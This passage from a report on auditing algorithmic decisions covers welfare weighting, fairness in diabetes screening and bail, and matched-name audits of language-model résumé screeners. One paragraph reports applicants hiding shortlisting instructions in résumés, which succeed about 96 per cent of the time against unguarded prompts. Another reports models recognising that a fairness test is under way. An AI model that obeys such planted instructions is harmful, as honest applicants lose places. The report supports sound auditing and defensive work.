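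In the simplest model, a judge follows the scores only if they have appeared in more than some fraction τ of past cases. If τ is 0.6 and the trial provides scores in half of all cases, the judge ignores them and the trial finds no effect. If the court then adopts the tool in every case, the judge always follows the scores. A correctly randomised trial would therefore give the wrong estimate of the policy's effect.

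Raji and Liu model two other ways judges may respond to the tool. Judges with limited time may pay less attention to high-risk warnings as these become more frequent, so the cut-off for issuing a warning affects the result. Judges who learn that the tool has made mistakes may stop trusting it. In both models, a defendant's outcome depends on the scores the judge saw in earlier cases, which breaks the usual assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This could also distort comparisons between groups. If judges in poorer districts see more warnings and tire of them, researchers might attribute the resulting difference to the defendants rather than to the judges' workload.

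There is still little evidence of these responses from trials of risk scores. Raji and Liu draw on psychology and economics to describe the responses, then use simulations based on the Dane County data to show that the responses could change the estimated effect. In the Colorado trial, teams usually consulted the score even though it was hidden for many families, so they did not react like the judge in the simplest model. They might still have used it differently if it had always been available.

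Researchers can test for this by randomising twice. They first randomly assign each judge or team a share of cases in which the score will appear, such as a quarter, half or all, and then randomly choose which cases those are. If the score has a larger effect for judges or teams that see it more often, a trial that showed it in half of all cases would have underestimated the effect of full adoption. This design needs many judges or teams.

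## Adding up gains and losses for each group

A trial or natural experiment gives an evaluator an estimated effect for each group. To judge the system as a whole, the evaluator has to combine those estimates, which requires deciding how much one group's loss counts against another's gain.

### A weighted total

For each group g, let n be the number of people, e the average effect on them compared with the baseline, and w the group's welfare weight. The total is

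W = sum over groups of w × n × e

Suppose a system gives 900 people 10 units of benefit each and takes 30 units each from 100 other people. If every unit counts equally, the total is 9,000 − 3,000 = +6,000. If a unit lost by the 100 counts w times as much as a unit gained by the 900, the total is 9,000 − 3,000w, which is negative when w is above 3.

An evaluator can report this break-even weight without choosing a weight, and readers can decide whether the 100 deserve more than triple weight. One common reason for unequal weights is that money matters more to people who have less of it. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar is worth three times as much to someone with a third as much income.

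*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) describes two extreme ways to weight people's gains and losses. Utilitarian weights, in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, are equal for everyone. "Rawlsian" weights put all the weight on the worst-off person, who may not be one of the losers. If the 900 start with 50 units each and the 100 start with 200, Rawlsian weights favour the system.

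In the tax example, the comparison with random audits held the number of audits fixed, so every extra audit of a Black claimant meant one fewer for someone else. If all audits are equally burdensome, the gains and losses sum to zero when everyone is weighted equally, and weighting Black claimants more heavily makes the total negative.

A positive total also doesn't mean anyone compensates the losers. In the first example, each of the 900 could give up about 3.33 units to cover the 100's losses in full and still be better off. If they don't, the total is still +6,000 and the 100 are each 30 units worse off. An evaluator should therefore report each group's gain or loss alongside the total.

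### Why equal rates do not measure welfare

Selection rates and error rates don't measure how much a decision or mistake helps or harms the person affected. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with diabetes screening. Screening takes patients' time and money, and research suggests it is usually worthwhile for people whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5 per cent.

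Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, put numbers on this trade-off. They set the cost of screening at 1 unit and the benefit of finding a case at 70. For someone with risk p,

expected gain from screening = 70p − 1

The gain is positive when p is above 1/70, or about 1.4 per cent.

A single cut-off of 1.5 per cent selects 76 per cent of white patients, 88 per cent of Black patients, 90 per cent of Hispanic patients and 93 per cent of Asian patients. Doctors could equalise these rates by screening the 85 per cent of each group at highest risk, which would lower the cut-off to about 1 per cent for white patients and raise it to about 2.5 per cent for Asian patients. But this would make people in both groups worse off. A white patient with a 1.2 per cent risk would get a screening with an expected loss of 0.16 units,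 and an Asian patient with a 2 per cent risk would miss an expected gain of 0.4 units.

Equalising error rates causes the same problem. With the single cut-off, 1.7 per cent of white patients with diabetes go unscreened, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with diabetes. This is because more white patients have a low estimated risk, not because they face a stricter standard. Cut-offs of 0.9 per cent for white patients and 2.5 per cent for Asian patients would bring both error rates to 0.7 per cent, again by screening some people who should not expect to benefit and missing others who should.

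Medical researchers often use a related measure called net benefit. For a cut-off t, it is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

At a cut-off of 1/70, 69 unnecessary screenings cancel out the benefit of finding one case. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) applies the measure to each ethnic group separately. Its cut-off is a 15 per cent risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years, so six false alarms outweigh one correct warning.

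### Including race in diabetes risk estimates

A third popular fairness rule is to remove race from a model's inputs. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only age and body mass index. It estimates a 1.15 per cent risk for a slim 30-year-old Asian patient and so does not recommend screening, though the actual rate among such patients is close to 2 per cent. It estimates a 1.9 per cent risk for a slim 40-year-old white patient and recommends screening, though the actual figure is 1.3 per cent.

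Coots and colleagues used national survey data on about 18,000 people to estimate how much each group would gain from adding race and ethnicity to the model.

| Group | Same decision under both models | Average gain per person, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | 0.077 |
| White | 93% | 0.016 |
| Hispanic | 96% | 0.0005 |
| Black | 97% | 0.0004 |

Every group gains on average, so the weighted total rises for any positive weights an evaluator chooses. But the gain is small, about $1.50 per person overall if a screening costs $100, because few decisions change, and in those that do, the options are close in value.

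These figures leave out any harm from using race in medicine, such as stigma or lost trust. Coots and colleagues say that such harms could outweigh the clinical benefit. Black patients would be most exposed to them, because at $100 a screening they gain an average of only 4 cents. Even a slight loss of trust could leave them worse off while the total across groups stayed positive.

Gains and losses are larger when screening places are scarce. If the United States could screen only the riskiest half of its population, the cut-off would be a risk of about 6 per cent, and someone with a 5 per cent risk who missed out would lose an expected 2.5 units. Coots and colleagues estimate that adding race would then help racial minorities about ten times as much. But because the number of screenings would be fixed, any extra places for minorities would have to come from other patients, so white patients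 would probably lose on average.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, likewise conclude that the benefit may be larger under rationing. They applied the framework to cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They assumed that the models that included race were accurate, which a hospital would need to check.

### When a fairness constraint leaves every group worse off

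Developers often try to make a system fairer by choosing the most accurate model whose results differ between groups by no more than a set amount. Hu and Chen proved that tightening this limit can leave both groups and the decision-maker worse off. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a favourable decision, such as a loan.

For example, a hypothetical lender has three possible models and must now keep the gap in approval rates to at most 10 percentage points.

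| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap (points) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 40% | 20 | 10% |
| Stricter with both groups | 45% | 35% | 10 | 14% |
| More generous to group B | 55% | 45% | 10 | 15% |

The lender picks the second model because it is the more accurate of the two that meet the limit. Both groups get fewer loans, and the lender makes more errors. The third model would have helped group B, but approving more people does not in itself improve the objective or help meet the limit.

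Hu and Chen tested the idea on the Adult dataset, census records that researchers often use to compare models. As the limit tightened, the welfare of men and women sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Over some ranges, tightening it changed the model without changing the decision for anyone. The limit applied to an easier-to-optimise proxy for the gap, and Hu and Chen argue that many similar proxies would give the same result.

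This is a good reason not to assume that a smaller gap helps the disadvantaged group, but it does not show that fairness constraints usually do harm. The welfare measure is also crude, because it counts every favourable decision as a benefit, even a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

### Objections to relying on totals

Many people care about how a benefit is divided as well as how large it is. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. Half of the 10,000 people with court dates are Black and half are white. As in Boston, the Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more.

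Spending a budget for rides to court to maximize appearances produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30 per cent of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides produces 710 extra appearances. In a survey of 144 Americans, only 19 per cent preferred the option with the most appearances, and the most popular choice was an equal split. Welfare weights can reflect part of this preference by counting an appearance by a Black resident more heavily.

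Other objections are harder to express as weights. At any fixed weight, a large enough gain to the 900 outweighs the loss to the 100, but many people believe that no gain to others can outweigh a right. Someone who believes that doctors should never treat patients differently because of race will not be persuaded by a benefit of $1.50 or even $150. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept this position as defensible. They also mention the concern that using race encourages belief in inherent differences between races, which could damage people's equal standing even if their health improved.

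A total also leaves out how people got to their current position. If past housing discrimination pushed Black residents away from the courthouse, the plan with the most appearances gives them fewer rides because of that injustice. Similarly, Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that "merit", such as a worker's productivity, can itself be a product of social inequality.

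These are good reasons not to treat the total as final, but knowing who gains and loses is no less useful. A hospital that leaves race out on principle should still know that about one in seven Asian patients would miss a worthwhile screening. Fairness statistics have the same problem with context. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that they have only a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that evaluators must examine the organisations and politics around a system.

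### Who gains and loses when an algorithm changes

Kasy and Abebe distinguish merit, which the decision-maker wants to predict, from the outcome that matters to the person. Predictive parity, a common fairness standard, requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit. Suppose a firm knows only which group each applicant belongs to and hires everyone, then acquires a perfect test and hires only the productive applicants. Predictive parity improves because everyone hired is now equally productive, but some people have lost their jobs.

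Kasy and Abebe propose estimating how a change of algorithm would affect the whole distribution of outcomes. The evaluator chooses an outcome, a population and a measure of welfare or inequality. For an average outcome, the calculation for each person is

expected change = (change in the chance of selection) × (effect of selection on that person)

Averaging the results within each group shows which groups gain and which lose. The evaluator can include people whom the algorithm never assesses, to see whether the algorithm widens inequality in society at large. The evaluator can estimate the effects of selection from a trial, or from records in which selection was as good as random among people with the same recorded features.

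They tried this on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The table compares the actual scores with two alternatives. One lowers Black defendants' scores by a point and raises white defendants' by a point, and the other predicts reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | High scorers who reoffended, Black / white | Average days in jail, Black / white | Gap (days) | Range of the middle half of defendants (days) |
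|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves with each row, but the racial gap in jail time is almost twice as large with the actual scores as with the adjusted ones. Perfect prediction barely changes that gap but makes jail time much more unequal among individuals.

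The estimates depend on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that defendants with the same recorded features receive different scores essentially at random. The estimates also cover only time in jail, so they leave out the people who would have been victims of any crimes that perfect prediction might prevent.

### The weights a policy implies

An evaluator can also infer from a policy the weights that would justify it. Hu and Chen show that these weights are inversely proportional to how much each person gains. For example, if a programme gives equal priority to someone who would gain 2 units and someone who would gain 6, each unit of the first person's gain must count three times as much as each unit of the second's. Kasy and Abebe suggest using such weights to measure people's social power.

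Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, applied the idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. It ranked households by a poverty score. Their model is

value of helping a household = w × (a + b₁ × effect on consumption + b₂ × effect on child sickness + b₃ × effect on missed school)

Here w is the household's welfare weight, a is the value of the payment regardless of its effects, and each b is the value of changing one outcome.

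They first estimated how much different kinds of household benefited, which was possible because the government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the rest waited until 2000. They then searched for the values of w and b that best reproduced the programme's ranking of 7,767 households.

Separating benefits from weights requires characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not the weight it receives in the policy. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, met this condition. If officials favoured households with a particular mix, the estimated weights could be wrong.

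The programme ranked indigenous households higher than otherwise similar ones, but indigenous households also gained much more from it, especially in consumption. If all households had benefited equally, the ranking would imply that indigenous households had about 1.8 times the weight of others. After allowing for the difference in gains, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that indigenous households had about 16 per cent less weight than similar households (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 4 to 20 per cent less). A policy that weighted everyone equally would have ranked indigenous households even higher.

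The weight on indigenous households depends on how the researchers measure benefits. Their main estimate uses the logarithm of consumption, so a given sum counts for more in a poor household. When they counted every peso equally, the weight became positive, but it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking suggests. The evidence that the ranking exaggerates any favouritism is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programme disfavoured indigenous households.

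A revised score from 2003 implied a slightly higher weight for indigenous households than for others. That weighting was closer to the preferences of Mexican residents whom the researchers surveyed in 2023. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026) suggests that community groups could use the method to examine a proposed policy before a public hearing.

Implied weights do not reveal what officials intended, since officials may have been wrong about who would benefit. The method also needs good estimates of how much different people gain.

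### Losses hidden by a group's average

The opening example assumed that each of the 900 people gained 10 units, but a trial would reveal only their average gain. The average would also be 10 if 750 of them gained 20 and the other 150 lost 40. If losses count three times as much as gains, the total for all 1,000 people is zero in the original example but −12,000 in this one.

Even a perfect trial cannot show which description is right, because nobody experiences both the old system and the new one. Suppose half of jobseekers find work under an old counselling programme and the same share do under its replacement. The average effect is zero, which is consistent with both rows of this table.

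| Per 100 jobseekers | Work under either | Work under neither | Work only under the old | Work only under the new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change affects nobody | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The change affects everybody | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The new programme harms nobody in the first line and half of all jobseekers in the second. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest range for the harmed fraction that the data can support. Let p₀ be the share who do well under the old system and p₁ the share who do well under the new one. Then

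larger of 0 and (p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ smaller of p₀ and (1 − p₁)

The upper limit holds because anyone harmed would do well under the old system and badly under the new one. In Richens and colleagues' example, treatment 2 raised recovery from 50 to 80 per cent, so the share of patients harmed is between 0 and 20 per cent.

Information about people narrows the range for the share who could be harmed. Suppose half of the jobseekers have recent work experience, and their success rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent under the new programme. The others' rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent, so the overall average stays at 50 per cent. The new programme must harm at least 20 per cent of the experienced jobseekers, which is 10 per cent of everyone. It can harm at most 40 per cent of the experienced jobseekers and 20 per cent of the others, which is 30 per cent of everyone. Without the information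 about work experience, the range would be 0–50 per cent.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that compared private and public job counselling. Switching from private to public counselling slightly increased the average chance of finding work within six months. Without using jobseekers' characteristics, Kallus could not tell whether the switch harmed anyone. Using them raised the lower limit on the share of people harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been worse off.

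The method cannot identify the individuals harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the types of people for whom the average effect is zero or negative, such as the experienced jobseekers in the example.

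## Running matched-application audits on language models

Employers have begun to screen résumés with large language models. These models are general-purpose, so an auditor has no hiring formula or label to check. But researchers can send a model as many invented applications as they like, which makes matched-pair audits easy to adapt.

### A model as the recruiter

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design that Kline and colleagues used on large employers. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level American jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one advert and one applicant, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether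 to arrange a phone interview.

The researchers ran all 24,024 pairs through each of 14 models, which produced over 670,000 answers, about eight times the number of applications that Kline and colleagues sent. This scale was possible because the audit leaves out the employer. No vacancy exists, no recruiter can overrule the model and nobody gains or loses a job. The prompt is also the researchers' guess at what an employer would write. A gap in the answers therefore harms real applicants only if an employer uses the same model in a similar way.

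When both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair contributes nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named applicant does. For N pairs,

gap = (b − c) / N

McNemar statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and the statistic is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Pairs for the same advert are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole adverts and reached the same conclusion.

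| Model | Yes answers | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |

Pairing applicants makes small gaps easier to detect. The standard error of Gemma-4-31B's gap is about 0.1 points. With the same number of unmatched applicants, the standard error would be about 0.46 points, too large to detect a gap of 0.67.

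GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names, by about as much as the employers in the field experiment did. Seven later models favoured Black names by margins that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Two more also favoured Black names, but not significantly after the correction, and four showed no detectable gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for differences by sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against bias reversed the direction. This is plausible, but they did not test it and had only one model from 2023.

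The size of a gap also depends on how many applicants the model approves. GPT-3.5-turbo approved nearly everyone, so the Black-to-white ratio of approval rates was 0.98, far above the four-fifths guideline. The relative gap was larger among rejections, at about 10 per cent of Black-named applicants and 8 per cent of white-named ones. An employer that interviews one applicant in 20 would need a much stricter prompt, and this experiment does not show what the gap would then be.

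### Names that change answers without favouring a group

GPT-oss-120b had no detectable racial gap, yet its two answers differed in 2,803 pairs, or nearly 12 per cent. It approved few applicants, so in roughly 60 per cent of the pairs with any approval, it approved only one of the two. Some of these answers might have differed even with the same name, because models can give varying answers even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. Gao and colleagues treated the answers as repeatable, so their counts do not separate the effect of a name from random variation.

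In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, each with three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. They generated each summary twice under each of eight names. The facts barely changed with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes did. In one pair, the same candidate for chief executive had "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another.

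Two judge models then scored each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. If k of the eight versions reach the cut-off, k(8 − k) of the 28 possible pairs of names lead to opposite decisions. If six versions reach it, for example, that is 12 pairs, or 43 per cent. The table gives the average share of such pairs at a cut-off of 6, for summaries written by the model Gemma.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
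|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read résumés, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, the group differences disappeared, but changing the name reversed the decision more often. An audit that compared only group averages would therefore have approved the second setup.

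Most of this instability occurs even when the name stays the same. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name sharply altered the wording of the fourth sentence, writing the sentence again under the same name also sharply altered it. This affects applicants of every group. An employer could find many of these cases without knowing anyone's race by running each application twice, and could then send the unstable ones to a person.

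### When an audit finds no gap

In a study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated applications one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using 12 profiles in each field and 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications at a time.

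The plan specified 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in three fields and three formats. None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

A result like this can mean that the models are unbiased or that the test is too weak to detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gaps in the charity study were smaller than 0.10, so this check does not show which explanation is right.

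An equivalence test is more informative. The auditor first states a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and concludes that no such gap exists only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between minus and plus the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings from the charity study.

| Format | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
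|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gap of 0.090 ruled out | Gap of 0.090 ruled out | Gap of 0.090 ruled out |
| Ranking | Gap of 0.067 ruled out | Open (smallest detectable gap 0.132) | Open (smallest detectable gap 0.232) |

The hiring ranking was inconclusive at first. The researchers then added 12,000 ranked applications, which narrowed the interval for Black names to about −0.04 to +0.05 positions. They disclose that they decided to add these applications after seeing the first result.

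The results rule out a gap of 0.090, but there may be a smaller one. Black-named job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white-named ones, and the uncorrected interval just excludes zero. This matches the direction of most of Gao and colleagues' results for later models. The yes-or-no decisions are harder to reconcile with those results, because Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for hiring excludes gaps of more than about half a point. The applications may explain the difference. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only in a borderline case, and Vohra and Ravikiran's 12 profiles may include few of those, whereas Gao and colleagues used thousands of adverts.

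### List position, ties and recognisable tests

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 of a position. In standard deviations, that was about twice the largest demographic effect, though the data are insufficient to establish which is really larger. The direction of this order effect varies between models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that four other models picked the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, the order effect could persistently disadvantage people with certain surnames.

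Whether the auditor permits ties can matter even more. Suppose a model would rate 96 of 100 pairs as ties and favor each group in two of the other four. If the auditor forbids ties, and some trivial tendency in the model gives 70 of the 96 to one group, that group wins 72 pairs and the other wins 28, a ratio of 0.39.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) obtained exactly that ratio, 0.39, relative to Anglo applicants when they forced models to choose one applicant from each pair. When they allowed ties, seven of their nine models rated at least 94 per cent of pairs equal and the disparity disappeared, so they call the 0.39 spurious. It is a poor measure of the models' preferences, but an employer whose software must pick one applicant from each pair would still get the forced choices, whatever their cause. The auditor should therefore use the same rule on ties as the deployed tool.

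Models can also identify when they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one application under four names from different racial groups, and later asked it what the request had been for. The models always picked a test of fairness or bias when given a list of purposes, and described 89 per cent of these requests that way when answering in their own words.

The models also ranked the four applications equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. Such a comparison gives the auditor nothing to measure. To disguise the test, the researchers mixed strong and weak profiles and gave each racial group an equal share of every quality level and list position. The models then mentioned fairness in only 2 per cent of their open answers.

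That balance is easy to lose. When the researchers reworded the rating instructions, Black-named applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower because a scheduling error had attached more of the Black names to weak applications. The gap disappeared once each application had an equal share of names from each group.

### Realistic prompts

Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts contained little beyond the application and the question. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested prompts more like an employer's. All their prompts told the model not to discriminate. In a simple version, the racial gap was under 2 percentage points for the four open models they tested. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates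 rose to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. An audit that looked only for harm to minorities would miss the white and male applicants who lose out.

The effect was hard to predict. With a description of Meta in the prompt, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned with the top-10-per-cent instruction. In 63 cases where changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

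Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about each group and took the difference as a direction, u. At each step of processing, they replaced every activation v with

v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, every applicant ends up at 3. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, at a cost of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. An employer can do this only with a model whose internals it can edit, which excludes most commercial ones.

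### Dialect and other cues

A model may infer more than race from a name. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, asked four models what they associated with 30 names. One model associated 93 per cent of the Black-coded names with lower social status, while another associated none. The same list of names can therefore test different things in different models.

Names are also the cue that developers are most likely to have trained models to ignore. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues instead varied dialect. They gave models texts in African American English or Standard American English, without stating anyone's race, and asked about the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback made the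 models' racism less open but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested the effects of names and dialect on the same 19 models. Black names raised the share of people the models judged hireable by 3.1 percentage points on average. Writing the same self-introduction in African American English lowered it by 30.5 points, and every model showed a penalty. An audit that used only names would have suggested that these models slightly favour Black applicants.

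The dialect result rests on 15 pairs of short texts. Few people write a résumé in dialect, so the result matters more for chat interviews and messages to recruiters. Other work suggests that the penalty is not limited to those texts. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives relevant to housing. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, compared 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning and found larger gaps when the model saw both versions together. A tool that ranks applicants against each other may therefore penalise dialect more than one that scores them separately.

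Removing names from applications does not remove other cues to an applicant's background. Chen and Xiao wrote résumés that differed only in a passage about community work and interests. Models identified the intended ethnic background in 76 per cent of cases overall, and in every case when the passage was explicit. But their ratings of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model's ability to infer someone's background is a reason to test for bias, but it does not prove that the model uses that background in its ratings.

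### Whether the model picks the better applicant

A model that chose applicants by coin toss would pass an audit that only varies names, because it would treat every group alike, but it would also reject half of the best applicants. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested competence as well. They generated résumés that met every requirement in real job adverts, then made better or worse versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications. A valid screener should pick the better version, and should decline to choose between two résumés with the same qualifications but different demographic signals.

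| Model (software engineering jobs) | Picked the better résumé | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

An auditor needs to measure both whether a model recognises the better applicant and whether it treats equally qualified applicants fairly. Llama 3.3 70B appeared almost perfectly fair between equals, but it also declined to choose in many cases where one applicant was clearly better. Gemma 3 12B recognised better applicants but usually picked a winner between equals. Every model found small differences harder. When the résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one 83 to 90 per cent of the time across all the jobs tested. Performance also fell by an average of 9 points on real résumés.

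A model can score two résumés differently but give both the same yes-or-no decision. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. Neither format is safe to rely on without a trial on the employer's own jobs, because the score that best matched a yes ranged from 53 to 73 across models.

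Roy and colleagues also tested caste, comparing surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes with other surnames. They found no significant difference overall, but some individual scores differed widely. One model scored the same résumé, which lacked two qualifications, 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". They chose these examples after seeing the results, and found others in the opposite direction.

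Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in their résumés, such as an order to shortlist them. These succeeded about 96 per cent of the time when nothing in the prompt guarded against them. Marking the résumé text as separate from the employer's instructions and stating explicitly who may change a decision cut the success rate to below 6 per cent. Without such protection, honest applicants could lose places to people who hide instructions, and an audit that varies only the names on applications would not detect this.

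### From scores to places

Many audits report the difference between two groups' average scores. Suppose four applicants from group A each score 80, while four from group B score 85, 85, 85 and 65. Both groups average 80, but an employer hiring the three highest scorers would choose only people from group B.

In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten models score résumés, simulated the selection of a few applicants from each pool, and compared common bias measures with the resulting gaps in who was selected. The average score gap had a correlation of only 0.13 with the selection gaps. Some models that looked fairest by the usual measures produced larger selection gaps than other models.

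A measure called the rank-biserial correlation did much better, with a correlation of 0.86. It compares every member of one group with every member of the other, then subtracts the share of comparisons the first group loses from the share it wins. In the example, Group B wins 12 of 16 comparisons and loses 4, for a value of +0.5.

This measure can also fail, because it uses the whole ranking while an employer selects only from the top. If group B had scored 95, 75, 75 and 75, the measure would be −0.5, but a single place would still go to group B. An auditor who knows the number of places can avoid this problem by simulating the selection and reporting each group's share of the places. The correlation of 0.86 comes from small, older models and pools of eight applicants.

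The choice of measure mattered less when the same models graded essays, where the average gap correlated with selection at 0.89. The résumé scores were more lopsided and had more extreme values, so their averages were a weaker guide to who ranked highest.

### What to require of an audit

An employer should audit the setup it will use, including the model, prompt, answer format, cut-off and rule for ties. The applications should include many borderline cases, since those are the ones where a name can change the decision. The auditor should randomise the order of the applications, vary dialect and affiliations as well as names, and check that each group's applications are equally strong.

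The auditor also needs to state in advance how small a gap the test should rule out. For a paired yes-or-no test, let d be the share of pairs with different answers and m the margin. An 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gap of m, if there is truly none, takes about

pairs needed = 8.56 × d / m²

Ruling out a 1-percentage-point gap between groups takes about 5,100 pairs of applications if changing the name changes the model's answer in 6 per cent of pairs, and twice as many if it does so in 12 per cent. Planting a gap of the same size in the data would test whether the analysis can detect it. Repeating each request shows how much of the variation in answers is noise. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which varies the names and universities of start-up founders, sends each of its 216 profiles to the model 25 times.

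Even a well-designed audit soon goes out of date, because providers replace and update their models. Within three years, OpenAI's models went from favouring white names by 2.12 points to favouring Black names by 0.61, and then to no detectable gap. An employer should repeat the audit whenever the model or the prompt changes.

A passing result also applies only to the groups and cues tested. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a public employment service in which equal results for men and women hid disparities by age and salary level. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found small name-based biases in a model built for decisions such as screening, but warns that its results "do not certify any model as fair for hiring". It tested changes to English-language CVs and did not cover disability, religion or social class.

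A model that passes a matched-application audit may still leave real applicants worse off. Like audits of human recruiters, the test misses any disadvantage that affected applicants' records before they applied. To find out who lost interviews or jobs because of the model, the employer would have to compare outcomes for its actual applicants with and without it.

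## Finding whose preferences a chatbot's training leaves out

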